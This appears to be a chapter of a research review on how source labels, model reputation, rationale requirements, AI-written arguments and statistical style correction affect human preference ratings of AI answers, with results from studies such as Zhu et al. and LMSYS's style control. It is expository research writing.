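The cleanest experiments change only the label on a text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) paired texts by people with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked the more readable of two encyclopedia paragraphs, the clearer and more relevant of two news summaries, or the paragraph that better supported an argument. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the labels swapped. The study collected 16,200 judgments.

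Workers who saw no labels also guessed which text a human had written. They were wrong about half the time for the paragraphs and arguments, and 43% of the time for the summaries.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the same three conditions to study literary style. Their human texts came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose the version that better matched each style.

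The table shows how often raters in the two studies chose the text a person had really written. The last column is the difference in that rate between correct and swapped labels.

| What raters looked for | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More readable paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Clearer, more relevant summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
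| Better support for an argument | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Closer match to a literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |

Zhu and colleagues report a preference of over 30% for text labeled as human. Correct labels raised the human text's share of choices by 15 or 16 percentage points, about a third of its share without labels. Swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22 points. In all four rows, the average of the two labeled conditions is within three points of the unlabeled result, so the labels seem to have shifted choices by about the same amount in either direction.

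For the encyclopedia paragraphs, the rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is equivalent to adding 0.66 to the human text's Bradley-Terry score. That is more than five times the 0.12 that corresponds to the 53% win rate Prolific found for flattery. A reward model receives the text but not the label, so it would attribute the extra wins to the writing itself. Zhu and colleagues warn that RLHF could in this way train models to match what raters expect of human authors.

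The 13.7-point bias in the literary study is less than half as large. The labels credited one version to "Queneau" and the other to "GPT-4", so part of the bias may reflect the named author's prestige. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only with AI systems as the raters.

One exercise suggests that labels matter less when raters can check the answer. It banned the letter "e", which Queneau's translator avoided and GPT-4 used nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled correctly, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human-written. With so few people, the drop could be due to chance, but the usual preference for the human label did not appear. The claim about nitrate is harder to check, so a rater would have more reason to rely on the source.

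In both studies, raters chose between texts on readability, clarity, persuasive support or style. These choices don't measure belief, since a person can prefer Queneau's science fiction to GPT-4's without believing anything different about the world.

### From preferring a text to believing it

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, came closer to measuring belief. They showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

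The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but it didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The label made people more skeptical, but participants judged a whole article rather than particular claims, and the researchers didn't compare true and false versions, so they didn't test whether it made people better or worse at telling truth from falsehood.

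Persuasion is another separate outcome. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), cites a study in which AI labels made political arguments less persuasive. In the British experiment, by contrast, perceived accuracy fell slightly, but opinions about the policy did not change.

Half of the British participants had first read that AI can produce human-like writing and that news organizations increasingly use it. The label had a weaker effect on these people, possibly because they already suspected that AI had written the unlabeled article. If so, readers still make assumptions about who wrote a text when the label is removed.

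In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels saying who wrote a text affect people's ability to spot bad reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no labels. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI.

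| Label on the comments | Logic rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments got about the same ratings under every label, with an average of 3.84. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points with no label and only 0.5 points with the human label. This is the best evidence that blinding can improve judgment, because the human label raised ratings of fallacious comments but not of sound ones. Participants who saw either label that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

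These ratings are closer to credibility judgments than ratings of style are, but they are not the same, because a fallacious comment can have a true conclusion. The pattern also differs from the British one, since the human label raised ratings compared with no label and the AI label did not lower them. Readers may assume that a journalist wrote an unlabeled page that looks like the BBC's, but they have no such reason to trust an anonymous comment.

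Source labels had the smallest effects on judgments of health messages. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) gave 142 young adults 15 anti-vaping tweets by people and 15 messages by Bloom, an early open language model. Participants rated how strongly each message put them off vaping and ranked all 30 from best to worst. Half the participants saw source labels, which were always correct.

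Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18. With labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. This narrowing of the gap was statistically significant but accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in ratings, and neither group's change was significant by itself. In the rankings, the AI messages stayed slightly ahead and labels made no significant difference, but sorting 30 similar messages is tedious, and careless ranking could have hidden a small effect.

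In a second study, 183 adults picked the five best messages instead. People with average attitudes toward AI picked fewer AI messages when they saw labels. The estimated drop was similar among people with more or less favorable attitudes, but the data were too noisy to confirm it in those groups.

The bias against AI varied too much across these experiments to sum up in a single figure. The largest shifts occurred when raters compared two texts side by side under opposing labels and had little else to separate them. The effects were much smaller for the British participants and the young adults, who rated texts one at a time.

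### A model's reputation

Raters of AI answers usually know the answers come from AI, so the model's name and reputation may matter more to them than the difference between human and machine. Morabito and colleagues tested reputation directly by having 162 people read an accurate, overstated or understated description of a model before using it. Each description was a page listing a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The inaccurate pages described a stronger or weaker model from the same company, so someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

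The description affected ratings before anyone had used the model. On a seven-point scale, people rated the model's intelligence 5.46 on average when the page overstated its ability, 5.33 when the page was accurate, and 4.79 when the page understated it. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same order. After three tasks, the differences between the groups were smaller but had not disappeared.

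The direction of that remaining gap is striking because the people with the higher opinion of their model were, on average, using worse models. This follows from how the researchers built the groups, since a page could overstate only a weak or middling model and understate only a middling or strong one.

The finished work was better when the real model was stronger, but the description had no detectable effect. A small effect could have gone undetected because GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human graders, though the humans agreed with one another no better.

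The description did change how people worked. When inventing acronyms, those who expected a strong model sent shorter messages and more of them, and their final entries stayed closer to the model's wording. The model's name can therefore influence the answers a rater gets in a conversation, as well as the rating. To prevent this, a developer would have to hide the name from the start of the conversation, not just on the rating form.

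Every participant read some description, so the experiment does not show how people would have rated the models with no information. Participants also did not choose between two models. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an impression formed in advance can last through about 15 minutes or more of direct experience. Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects user ratings either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected of it.

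Developers who use AI systems as raters face the same problem. In the literary study, 13 AI models had an average bias of 34.3 points toward text labeled as human, two and a half times the human figure. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that swapping the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted the scores those models gave. But labels had little effect on three AI models that rated the news comments for Nahar and colleagues, so the bias depends on the task.

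*Label Effects* (2026) cautiously suggests that training on human preferences may have taught AI raters to rely on source labels as people do. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on source labels when judging trust, and the AI models tested also gave labels a disproportionate share of their attention.

### What raters can work out for themselves

Hiding the source doesn't change the writing, so blind raters can still reward warmth, fluency and agreement. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, favor very positive answers even though the models are anonymous. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, raters who saw unlabeled texts preferred the AI's most strongly when the texts were summaries. The AI summaries averaged 44 words, compared with 36 for the human ones. Length may explain some of that preference, and hiding the source would not remove its effect.

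Raters may also guess the source from the writing itself, though the evidence so far suggests that people are poor at telling AI text from human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably separate human writing from that of six language models. Expertise does not always help. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counseling sessions and correctly identified 56% of them as human or AI. Two thirds of the transcripts came from AI, so answering "AI" every time would have been more accurate.

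In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), however, users and therapists distinguished therapists' answers from a chatbot's at rates well above chance. Their ability to do so did not predict how they rated the answers.

Even a wrong guess about the source can affect a rating. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. Readers could not reliably tell whether AI had been involved, but their beliefs about it were linked to their ratings of clarity, comprehensiveness and credibility. The link may arise partly because readers who find an abstract vague conclude that AI wrote it.

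How much harm such guesses do depends on how often they are right. Suppose that believing a text is human raises its chance of winning a comparison by 15 percentage points, and believing it is AI lowers it by 15. If a fraction a of raters guess correctly, the human text's average gain is:

a × 15 - (1 - a) × 15 = (2a - 1) × 15

At 50% accuracy the gain is zero, because the wrong guesses cancel out the correct ones. At 60% it is 3 points, and at 90% it is 12. So blinding can work well even if every rater guesses the source, as long as the guesses are little better than chance.

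The calculation covers only the bias toward real human authors. People can also guess a text's source from its style, for example by assuming that the more readable of two texts is the human one. Readable text would then gain an extra advantage regardless of who wrote it, even with the source hidden.

No published study appears to have measured how often human raters can name the model behind an anonymous answer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested AI models instead. In *Frontier models need only one text*, they had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five AI models to identify the source of each text. The best three named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They did much worse with other companies' texts, and named the exact model only 6% to 11% of the time.

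The AI models also listed the clues they had used. They associated OpenAI's models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Anthropic's with dry wit and quiet endings, and Google's with stacked adjectives and clichés. Someone who uses one chatbot every day could plausibly learn to recognize such habits, but this is a guess. We also don't know whether AI raters identify companies when nobody asks them to. If they do, deleting the names will not fully hide the source from them.

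Users who can choose their own questions can identify a model more easily. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a program used forty one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color" to identify which of 94 models had written them, and it was right 92.5% of the time. A voter can also ask a model who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) did this on Chatbot Arena and traced 64 unreleased models to 10 companies. Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but it can't detect when a voter recognizes a model's style.

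### When the source is worth knowing

Relying on the source can make a rater more accurate. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no health questions correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when only one of them is right, which is the better model on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions and the weaker model on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A rater who knows nothing about health could therefore be right on 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86% of the disagreements by always siding with the better model. If the names were hidden, the rater would have to guess.

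Those votes would still be poor training data. The developer already knows which model wrote each answer and could side with the better one without paying a rater. The votes would also be wrong in the remaining 14% of disagreements, where the better model has made an error that a good label could correct. A parent deciding whether to boil the water has good reason to want to know the source, and developers can show it to users while hiding it from paid raters.

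The size of the loss in practice is unknown. Nahar and colleagues deliberately used labels that carried no useful information, and they suggest testing informative labels in future work. No published experiment appears to have given raters labels that predicted accuracy and then measured the loss from hiding them.

The closest evidence is a study of preferences described by Akpinar and colleagues. Students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT when they did not know the source, but showed a bias toward human experts once they saw labels. Trusting an expert is usually sensible, but here the labels led students away from good answers. People may also fail to use what they know about a source. In Germany, a news outlet's emotional headlines influenced participants' opinions of strangers even when the participants distrusted the outlet.

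Developers can avoid some of the loss by hiding only who or what wrote an answer and keeping the evidence in it. If the plain answer links to a health agency's page on nitrate, a blind rater can still open the page and check whether it supports the claim.

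## Requiring reasons and separate ratings

Hiding an answer's source doesn't make raters check the answer. A developer can encourage checking with a rationale requirement, which makes raters state the reasons or evidence for a rating. The developer can also ask for a separate accuracy rating, or give raters sources and fact-checking tools.

Requiring raters to give reasons could improve labels in three ways. Raters may look for evidence because they need something to write down. They may judge more carefully because they expect someone to read their reasons. And a reviewer can use the reasons to find bad labels, even if writing them didn't change the rater's judgment.

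The benefit of requiring reasons depends on what counts as a reason. Suppose a rater prefers the warm answer about well water and writes, "It sounds knowledgeable." The rater could write this without checking anything, and a reviewer would have nothing to check. If the rule required a quotation from the answer, the rater might copy the claim that a minute of hard boiling removes nitrate. The reviewer would then know which claim persuaded the rater, but the quotation wouldn't show that the claim is true. If the rule required a sentence from an independent source, the rater might find a health agency's statement that boiling does not remove nitrate. The rater would then have to change the rating or submit evidence against it.

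### Quoting the evidence

The most direct test of requiring raters to give reasons used search results rather than AI answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to particular searches. In one version, workers only rated each page. In another, they also had to paste two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. In a third, reviewers saw a worker's rating and quotation and either confirmed the rating or changed it.

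The researchers compared the results with expert assessors' labels. They ignored the content of the quotations when they calculated accuracy.

| Task | Smallest team | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 86% |
| Rating and quotation | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Rating and quotation, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% (one worker, four reviewers) |

The 15-point gain for single workers may overstate the benefit. If five independent workers are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote should be right about 76% of the time. But *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, gives 84% for a simple majority vote. The researchers combined ratings on a four-point scale before reducing them to "relevant" or "not relevant", which may explain part of the difference.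 The gain of six to eight points for five workers is a more cautious estimate.

The quotations added little time for practiced workers. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took longer to get used to the quotation task. In an earlier study of movie reviews, highlighting the words that supported each label doubled the labeling time.

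McDonnell and colleagues paid five cents per judgment in every version. Three judgments with quotations therefore cost 15 cents and were almost 90% accurate when combined, while five without quotations cost 25 cents and were 86% accurate.

Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that paying workers the same with or without the quotation requirement complicates the comparison. Some workers may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the quotation task because they expected it to take longer. If careless workers were more likely to leave, accuracy would have risen even if the requirement changed nobody's judgment. The researchers checked whether experience explained the gain, using the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss. Accuracy was higher with quotations among both experienced workers (78.5%, compared with 63%) and inexperienced ones (74.7%, compared with 61.5%). Experience is therefore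 an unlikely explanation, but the workers who did the quotation task may still have been more careful.

Requiring reasons would probably cost more for factual claims in AI answers than it did for page relevance. Workers judging relevance had already read the evidence, because it was on the page. A rater who needs evidence about nitrate has to look elsewhere. If comparing two answers takes two minutes and finding a source takes another three, the same wages buy 60% fewer labels.

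### Using reasons to check labels

In the version with reviewers, 22% of the first workers' ratings were wrong. Reviewers corrected 82% of these errors and introduced no new ones. In a pilot study, a worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a person looking for a dog to adopt, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed a new home, so the reviewer could see that the rating was probably a slip. However, the experiment had no version in which reviewers saw ratings without quotations, so it cannot show how much of their success depended on the quotations.

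Reasons can also expose errors by experts. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments of 5,000 pages, all with quotations. They then examined 200 pages on which the crowd's combined judgment conflicted with an expert's. They sided with the expert on 51.5% of these pages and judged the expert to be wrong on 21.5%. Most of the other conflicts were differences of opinion about what counts as relevant. A developer who grades raters against expert labels could also use the raters' reasons to find incorrect labels.

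Accuracy in this larger study was about 80%, compared with 92% in the first. The pages, searches and sampling method all differed, and every worker had to supply quotations, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the requirement helped. In a test on 370 pages, letting workers finish all the pages for one search before starting the next raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.1%.

Comparing the quotations with software is a less reliable way to check labels. The researchers assumed that accurate workers would tend to choose similar passages, so they tried discarding judgments whose quotations didn't resemble anyone else's. This raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the first study but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9% in the second. Shared quotations could be especially misleading for AI answers, because many raters might quote the same confident sentence about boiling.

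### Explaining why a headline is true

Two studies asked people for reasons why news headlines were true or false, but both measured willingness to share the headlines, not belief in them. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, asked 501 people how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them true. One group first had to explain how they knew that each headline was true or false. On a six-point scale, this group's willingness to share false headlines averaged 1.79, compared with 2.11 in the control group. For true headlines, the averages were almost the same, at 2.20 in the group that gave explanations and 2.17 in the control group.

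The explanations had about half as much effect on false headlines participants had already seen in the experiment (a drop of 0.22 points) as on new ones (0.42). Fazio suggests that the familiar headlines seemed truer, which would make them harder to reject. If so, requiring raters to give reasons may help least with misconceptions they have heard many times, such as the idea that boiling makes any water safe.

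The control group did not have to think about truth, so the explanation group may have become more cautious because they paused, considered accuracy or looked for reasons. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of considering accuracy from that of looking for reasons, with 1,668 participants. One group only said whether they would share each headline. A second group first judged whether the headline was accurate, a third also wrote down their reasons, and a fourth also ticked reasons on a checklist.

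| Added step | Change in sharing of true headlines | Change in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | -18% | -37% |
| Writing reasons | -14% | -27% |
| Ticking reasons on a checklist | -18% | -17% |

Each row compares a group with the one before it. Together, the accuracy question and the written reasons reduced sharing of true headlines by about 29% and of false ones by about 54%. The accuracy question accounted for more of these reductions than the written reasons did. The checklist made people share less but did not improve the mix of true and false headlines they shared, so choosing from ready-made reasons may work less well than writing one.

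These percentages make the steps look more selective than they were. Participants were less likely to share false headlines to begin with, so an equal drop in percentage points would be a larger relative drop for false headlines. Measured in percentage points, neither the accuracy question nor the written reasons clearly affected true and false headlines differently. General caution can still help on social media, where people can decline to share anything, but it is less useful to a rater who has to choose one of two answers.

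Sharing is also weak evidence of belief. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people why they would share headlines they thought were false, the most common reason, given in 22% of the explanations, was that the story was entertaining or that it would be funny to see who believed it.

### Reasons made up after the choice

A rater might choose the warm answer because it is soothing, then write that it is "more thorough" and believe it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson claimed that people can often observe their feelings but have little or no access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe how people asked to explain themselves can therefore give plausible but mistaken reasons. Critics replied that it is hard to test what people can observe about their own minds, and Wilson admitted in 2002 that the original claims had gone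 too far, according to *Introspection illusion*.

Invented reasons weaken audits, because a reviewer who sees a sensible reason may assume it explains the rating. In 2016, McDonnell and colleagues expected a plausible false reason to take about as much effort as honest work, which would discourage cheating. A chatbot can now write such a reason in seconds, so a reviewer has to check the evidence itself. This is quick if the rater has provided a link and a quotation.

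Looking for reasons can also change a choice for the worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and analyzing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler concluded that the analysis could draw attention to criteria that did not matter much.

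Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain that people may change their attitude when the reasons that happen to come to mind conflict with it. They accept that the new attitude could be better informed. But they worry that, because people often form satisfactory preferences without analysis, analyzing reasons may improve those preferences little and could make them worse.

The studies are a stronger objection to asking raters why they like an answer than to asking what evidence supports it. A person's enjoyment of a jam is most of the relevant evidence about it, and searching for reasons may obscure that enjoyment. The truth of a claim about nitrate doesn't depend on whether the rater likes it, and looking for a source can give the rater a fact they didn't have.

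Even requiring evidence could favor whatever is easiest to quote. A rater who knows some chemistry may sense that boiling can't remove nitrate but be unable to find a source quickly. If the form accepts only supported objections, the rater may drop a correct doubt. In the search experiments, workers typed a fixed phrase when no text on the page supported their judgment, which they did about 10% of the time. A form for AI answers could similarly let raters record doubts they can't confirm.

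### When expected scrutiny helps

In psychology, "accountability" means the expectation of having to justify a judgment to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and treated it as an open question whether accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

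According to Tetlock, accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly specific conditions. Before they decide, they must learn that they will be accountable. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. People who know what the audience thinks find it easiest to agree, while those who don't know have to anticipate objections from several directions.

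These conditions suggest how a developer might require raters to give reasons. Raters should learn about the requirement before they read the answers, because asking for reasons after they have chosen encourages them to defend the choice. They should be able to change a rating without penalty while they look for evidence. The reviewer should not tell them which answer, or style of answer, the company prefers.

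*Do the Right Thing* found that managers accountable to a known audience did not always emphasize the most accurate information and sometimes favored what that audience would find acceptable. In an advertising agency, for example, research staff might favor numbers because their supervisors do, while creative staff might favor empathy and personal judgment. Similarly, a rater whose supervisor often praises friendly answers could learn to defend the warm answer as "supportive".

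Paying raters to agree with one another could have a similar effect. Each rater's audience would then be the other raters, and someone who noticed the nitrate error might lose money if most of the others missed it. These are inferences from research on judgments other than ratings of AI answers.

### Reasons written by an AI

A developer could save raters' time by having an AI system supply the reasons. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people's judgments. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and the other about general knowledge, and selected a correct and a wrong answer for each. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom".

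GPT-4o then wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both of the arguments. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings from people who had seen no arguments. The averages for social situations were:

| Arguments shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
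|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This was also true for general knowledge, where the gap between correct and wrong answers fell from 1.94 points without arguments to between 1.05 and 1.46 with them. Presenting both sides did not restore the gap. The arguments usually added no evidence and only described circumstances in which an answer would be more or less likely.

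Oddly, an argument for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers who see an obvious answer described as "plausible" in an argument may think it is only plausible.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that a useful assistant would do. GPT-4o had to argue for and against every answer, so the side it took gave no clue to whether the answer was correct. An accurate assistant that argued only for what it judged correct would usually be on the right side. Another limitation is that participants rated plausibility, which is close to credibility but not identical. Still, AI arguments swayed people even on common-sense questions, where they needed no help. A rater who knows nothing about nitrate would be less able to resist a bad argument.

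### Reasons added to training data

Some researchers use reasons to train the model, without showing them to raters. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started with existing preference labels and had a language model explain why each chosen answer was better. They then trained models on both the labels and the explanations, with this loss:

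total loss = preference loss - γ × log P(explanation | question, answers, choice)

The preference loss is the standard one from direct preference optimization. The added term falls as the model gives the written explanation a higher probability, and γ sets the term's weight. In the best case, training with explanations needed only a third as much data as ordinary training. With the same amount of data, it raised the win rate against the starting model by 8% to 9%. Models trained with explanations were also less prone to long-winded answers and lost less truthfulness than models trained the ordinary way.

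These gains may be real, but they do not come from requiring raters to give reasons. The language model wrote its explanations after the raters had finished, so the explanations could not improve their judgments. It also had to justify whichever answer the raters had chosen. If a rater chose the warm answer about the well, the model might explain that it was "clear and accurate", and training would then reinforce a false reason as well as a bad label. Just and colleagues show mathematically that informative explanations can make preferences easier to predict, but that does not correct a mistaken preference.

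*PALMs* (2026), a later project that models the preferences of people in five countries, shows how easily AI can write reasons for either answer. It generated explanations for both the chosen and the rejected answers. Two annotators then checked 50 cases and scored how well the explanations reflected ideas such as personality, culture and moral values. The scores did not measure whether an explanation matched a real person's reasons for choosing, or whether the chosen answer was true.

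### Rating accuracy separately from liking

A separate accuracy rating would let a rater mark the warm answer as kinder and the plain one as more accurate. The developer could then decide how much weight to give kindness, instead of leaving each rater to decide without saying so.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, offer some evidence that the distinction matters. They analyzed people's preferences between answers to mathematical and reasoning questions, 1,367 of them from Chatbot Arena and 80 from another dataset. AI judges scored the answers for 12 qualities, including correctness and plausibility, defined as whether an answer "sounds right" regardless of truth. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of people's choices in a statistical model based on these scores.

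Both sounding right and being right therefore helped predict people's choices. But the people who made those choices didn't rate the 12 qualities. Only the AI judges and, for a sample, three of the researchers did. Li and colleagues recommend separate ratings because these reveal more about a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they did not test whether such ratings reduce the halo effect.

The halo effect can persist even when raters judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues asked about factual errors in a separate question, yet raters reported more of them in answers that responded to the wrong request. In HUMAINE, a single factor accounted for much of the variation in ratings. Neither study compared separate ratings with a single overall rating, so the halo effect might have been stronger without the separate questions.

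A hypothetical example shows when a separate accuracy rating could help. Suppose a rater's overall impression is 3 out of 5 for the plain answer and 5 for the warm one, and that each accuracy rating depends half on this impression and half on what the rater knows. A rater who knows about nitrate would otherwise give the plain answer 5 for accuracy and the warm one 2. The halo effect changes these ratings to 4 and 3.5, so the plain answer still scores higher on accuracy despite making a worse overall impression.

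Without the halo effect, a rater who knows nothing about nitrate might give both answers 3 for accuracy. The effect leaves the plain answer at 3 but raises the warm one to 4, so the developer gets an "accuracy" rating that mostly reflects warmth. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study seem to have had similar difficulty judging accuracy, since they gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating.

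Long forms may also worsen raters' judgments. In Wilson and Schooler's course experiment, some students had to evaluate every attribute of every course, and their choices also moved away from expert opinion. The researchers concluded that evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. A form with one question about accuracy avoids most of this risk. Placing that question before the overall choice might also remind raters to consider accuracy, as a similar question seemed to do for people deciding whether to share headlines.

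### Giving raters sources and checking tools

Access to sources may not be enough, since some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could search the web but never checked the chatbot's answers. A developer could put the relevant source next to the answers or require raters to open it.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI conversations with the source material in view. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. The experiment was designed to test the AI judge and had no group without the source, so it does not show whether having the source led annotators to prefer those answers.

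*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from checked preference data, comes closer to a comparison. The researchers relabeled part of their data in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original human-verified ones. People working without AI tools for fact-checking or specialist knowledge matched 81% of the labels on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. AI labeling guided by people matched 87% and 77%, and adding relevant examples raised these figures to 93% and 84%. AI labeling without human help matched the fewest, at 75% and 63%.

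Before the examples were added, the advantage over people working alone was larger on objective tasks, where there is more to look up. But the comparison changed both who produced the labels and which tools were available. Results were also measured against the project's own labels, and a method similar to the one that produced those labels would tend to agree with them even where they are wrong.

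The kind of help raters get also matters. A passage from a health agency lets the rater compare the claim about nitrate with evidence. With only a verdict from an AI checker, the rater has to trust another AI text, and people in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues often followed an AI's wrong suggestions. If the checker quoted and linked to its source, the rater could at least check the verdict against it.

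None of this measures whether sources reduce the halo effect. Researchers could test that by giving raters warm and plain versions of the same false claim, with or without a source that contradicts it. If sources reduce the halo effect, the warm version's advantage in accuracy ratings should be smaller when raters can see the source.

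## Correcting preference data after it is collected

Rating forms and fact-checking tools can only help raters who haven't yet decided. A developer who already has a million labels can't ask the raters to go back and check the answers, but can still estimate how much style influenced their choices and subtract that influence, add new examples to the data, or discard labels from unreliable raters.

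### Subtracting the effect of style

The usual statistical correction extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the style of an answer, as well as the strength of the model that wrote it, can explain a win:

logit P(A beats B) = s_A - s_B + g(z_A - z_B)

An analyst can correct for style by modeling the logit of the probability that a rater prefers model A's answer to model B's as s_A - s_B + g(z_A - z_B). The logit of a probability p, also called the log-odds, is log(p / (1 - p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, z_A and z_B measure a stylistic feature of their answers, such as length or warmth, and g is the change in log-odds for each unit of difference in that feature. If the analyst measures several features, each has its own g. The analyst estimates the strengths and g together from the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone.

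Suppose model A wins 62% of votes against model B when A's answer is one unit longer, and 53% when the answers are equally long. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.49 and 0.12. The difference in strength between the models is therefore 0.12, and g is 0.49 - 0.12 = 0.37. If A's answer is one unit longer in 80% of comparisons and equally long in the rest, A wins about 60% of all votes. The ordinary formula would put A 72 Elo points ahead, but accounting for length reduces the lead to 21 points.

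This calculation works only because the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always one unit longer than B's, the analyst could not tell from the votes between them whether people liked the model or the length, and would have to estimate g from votes on other models.

### Style control on public leaderboards

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced this correction in *Does style matter?* (2024). It measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted headers, lists and bold passages. For each measure, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The difference between 500 and 520 tokens counts as 0.02, and the difference between 20 and 40 counts as 0.33.

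After rescaling the features to make them comparable, LMSYS estimated g at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that is one unit longer has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. The correction changed some models' ranks considerably:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
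|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Prolific adjusted its HUMAINE votes in a similar way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone to the same formula, and length still had a much larger coefficient (0.238) than very positive wording (0.029).

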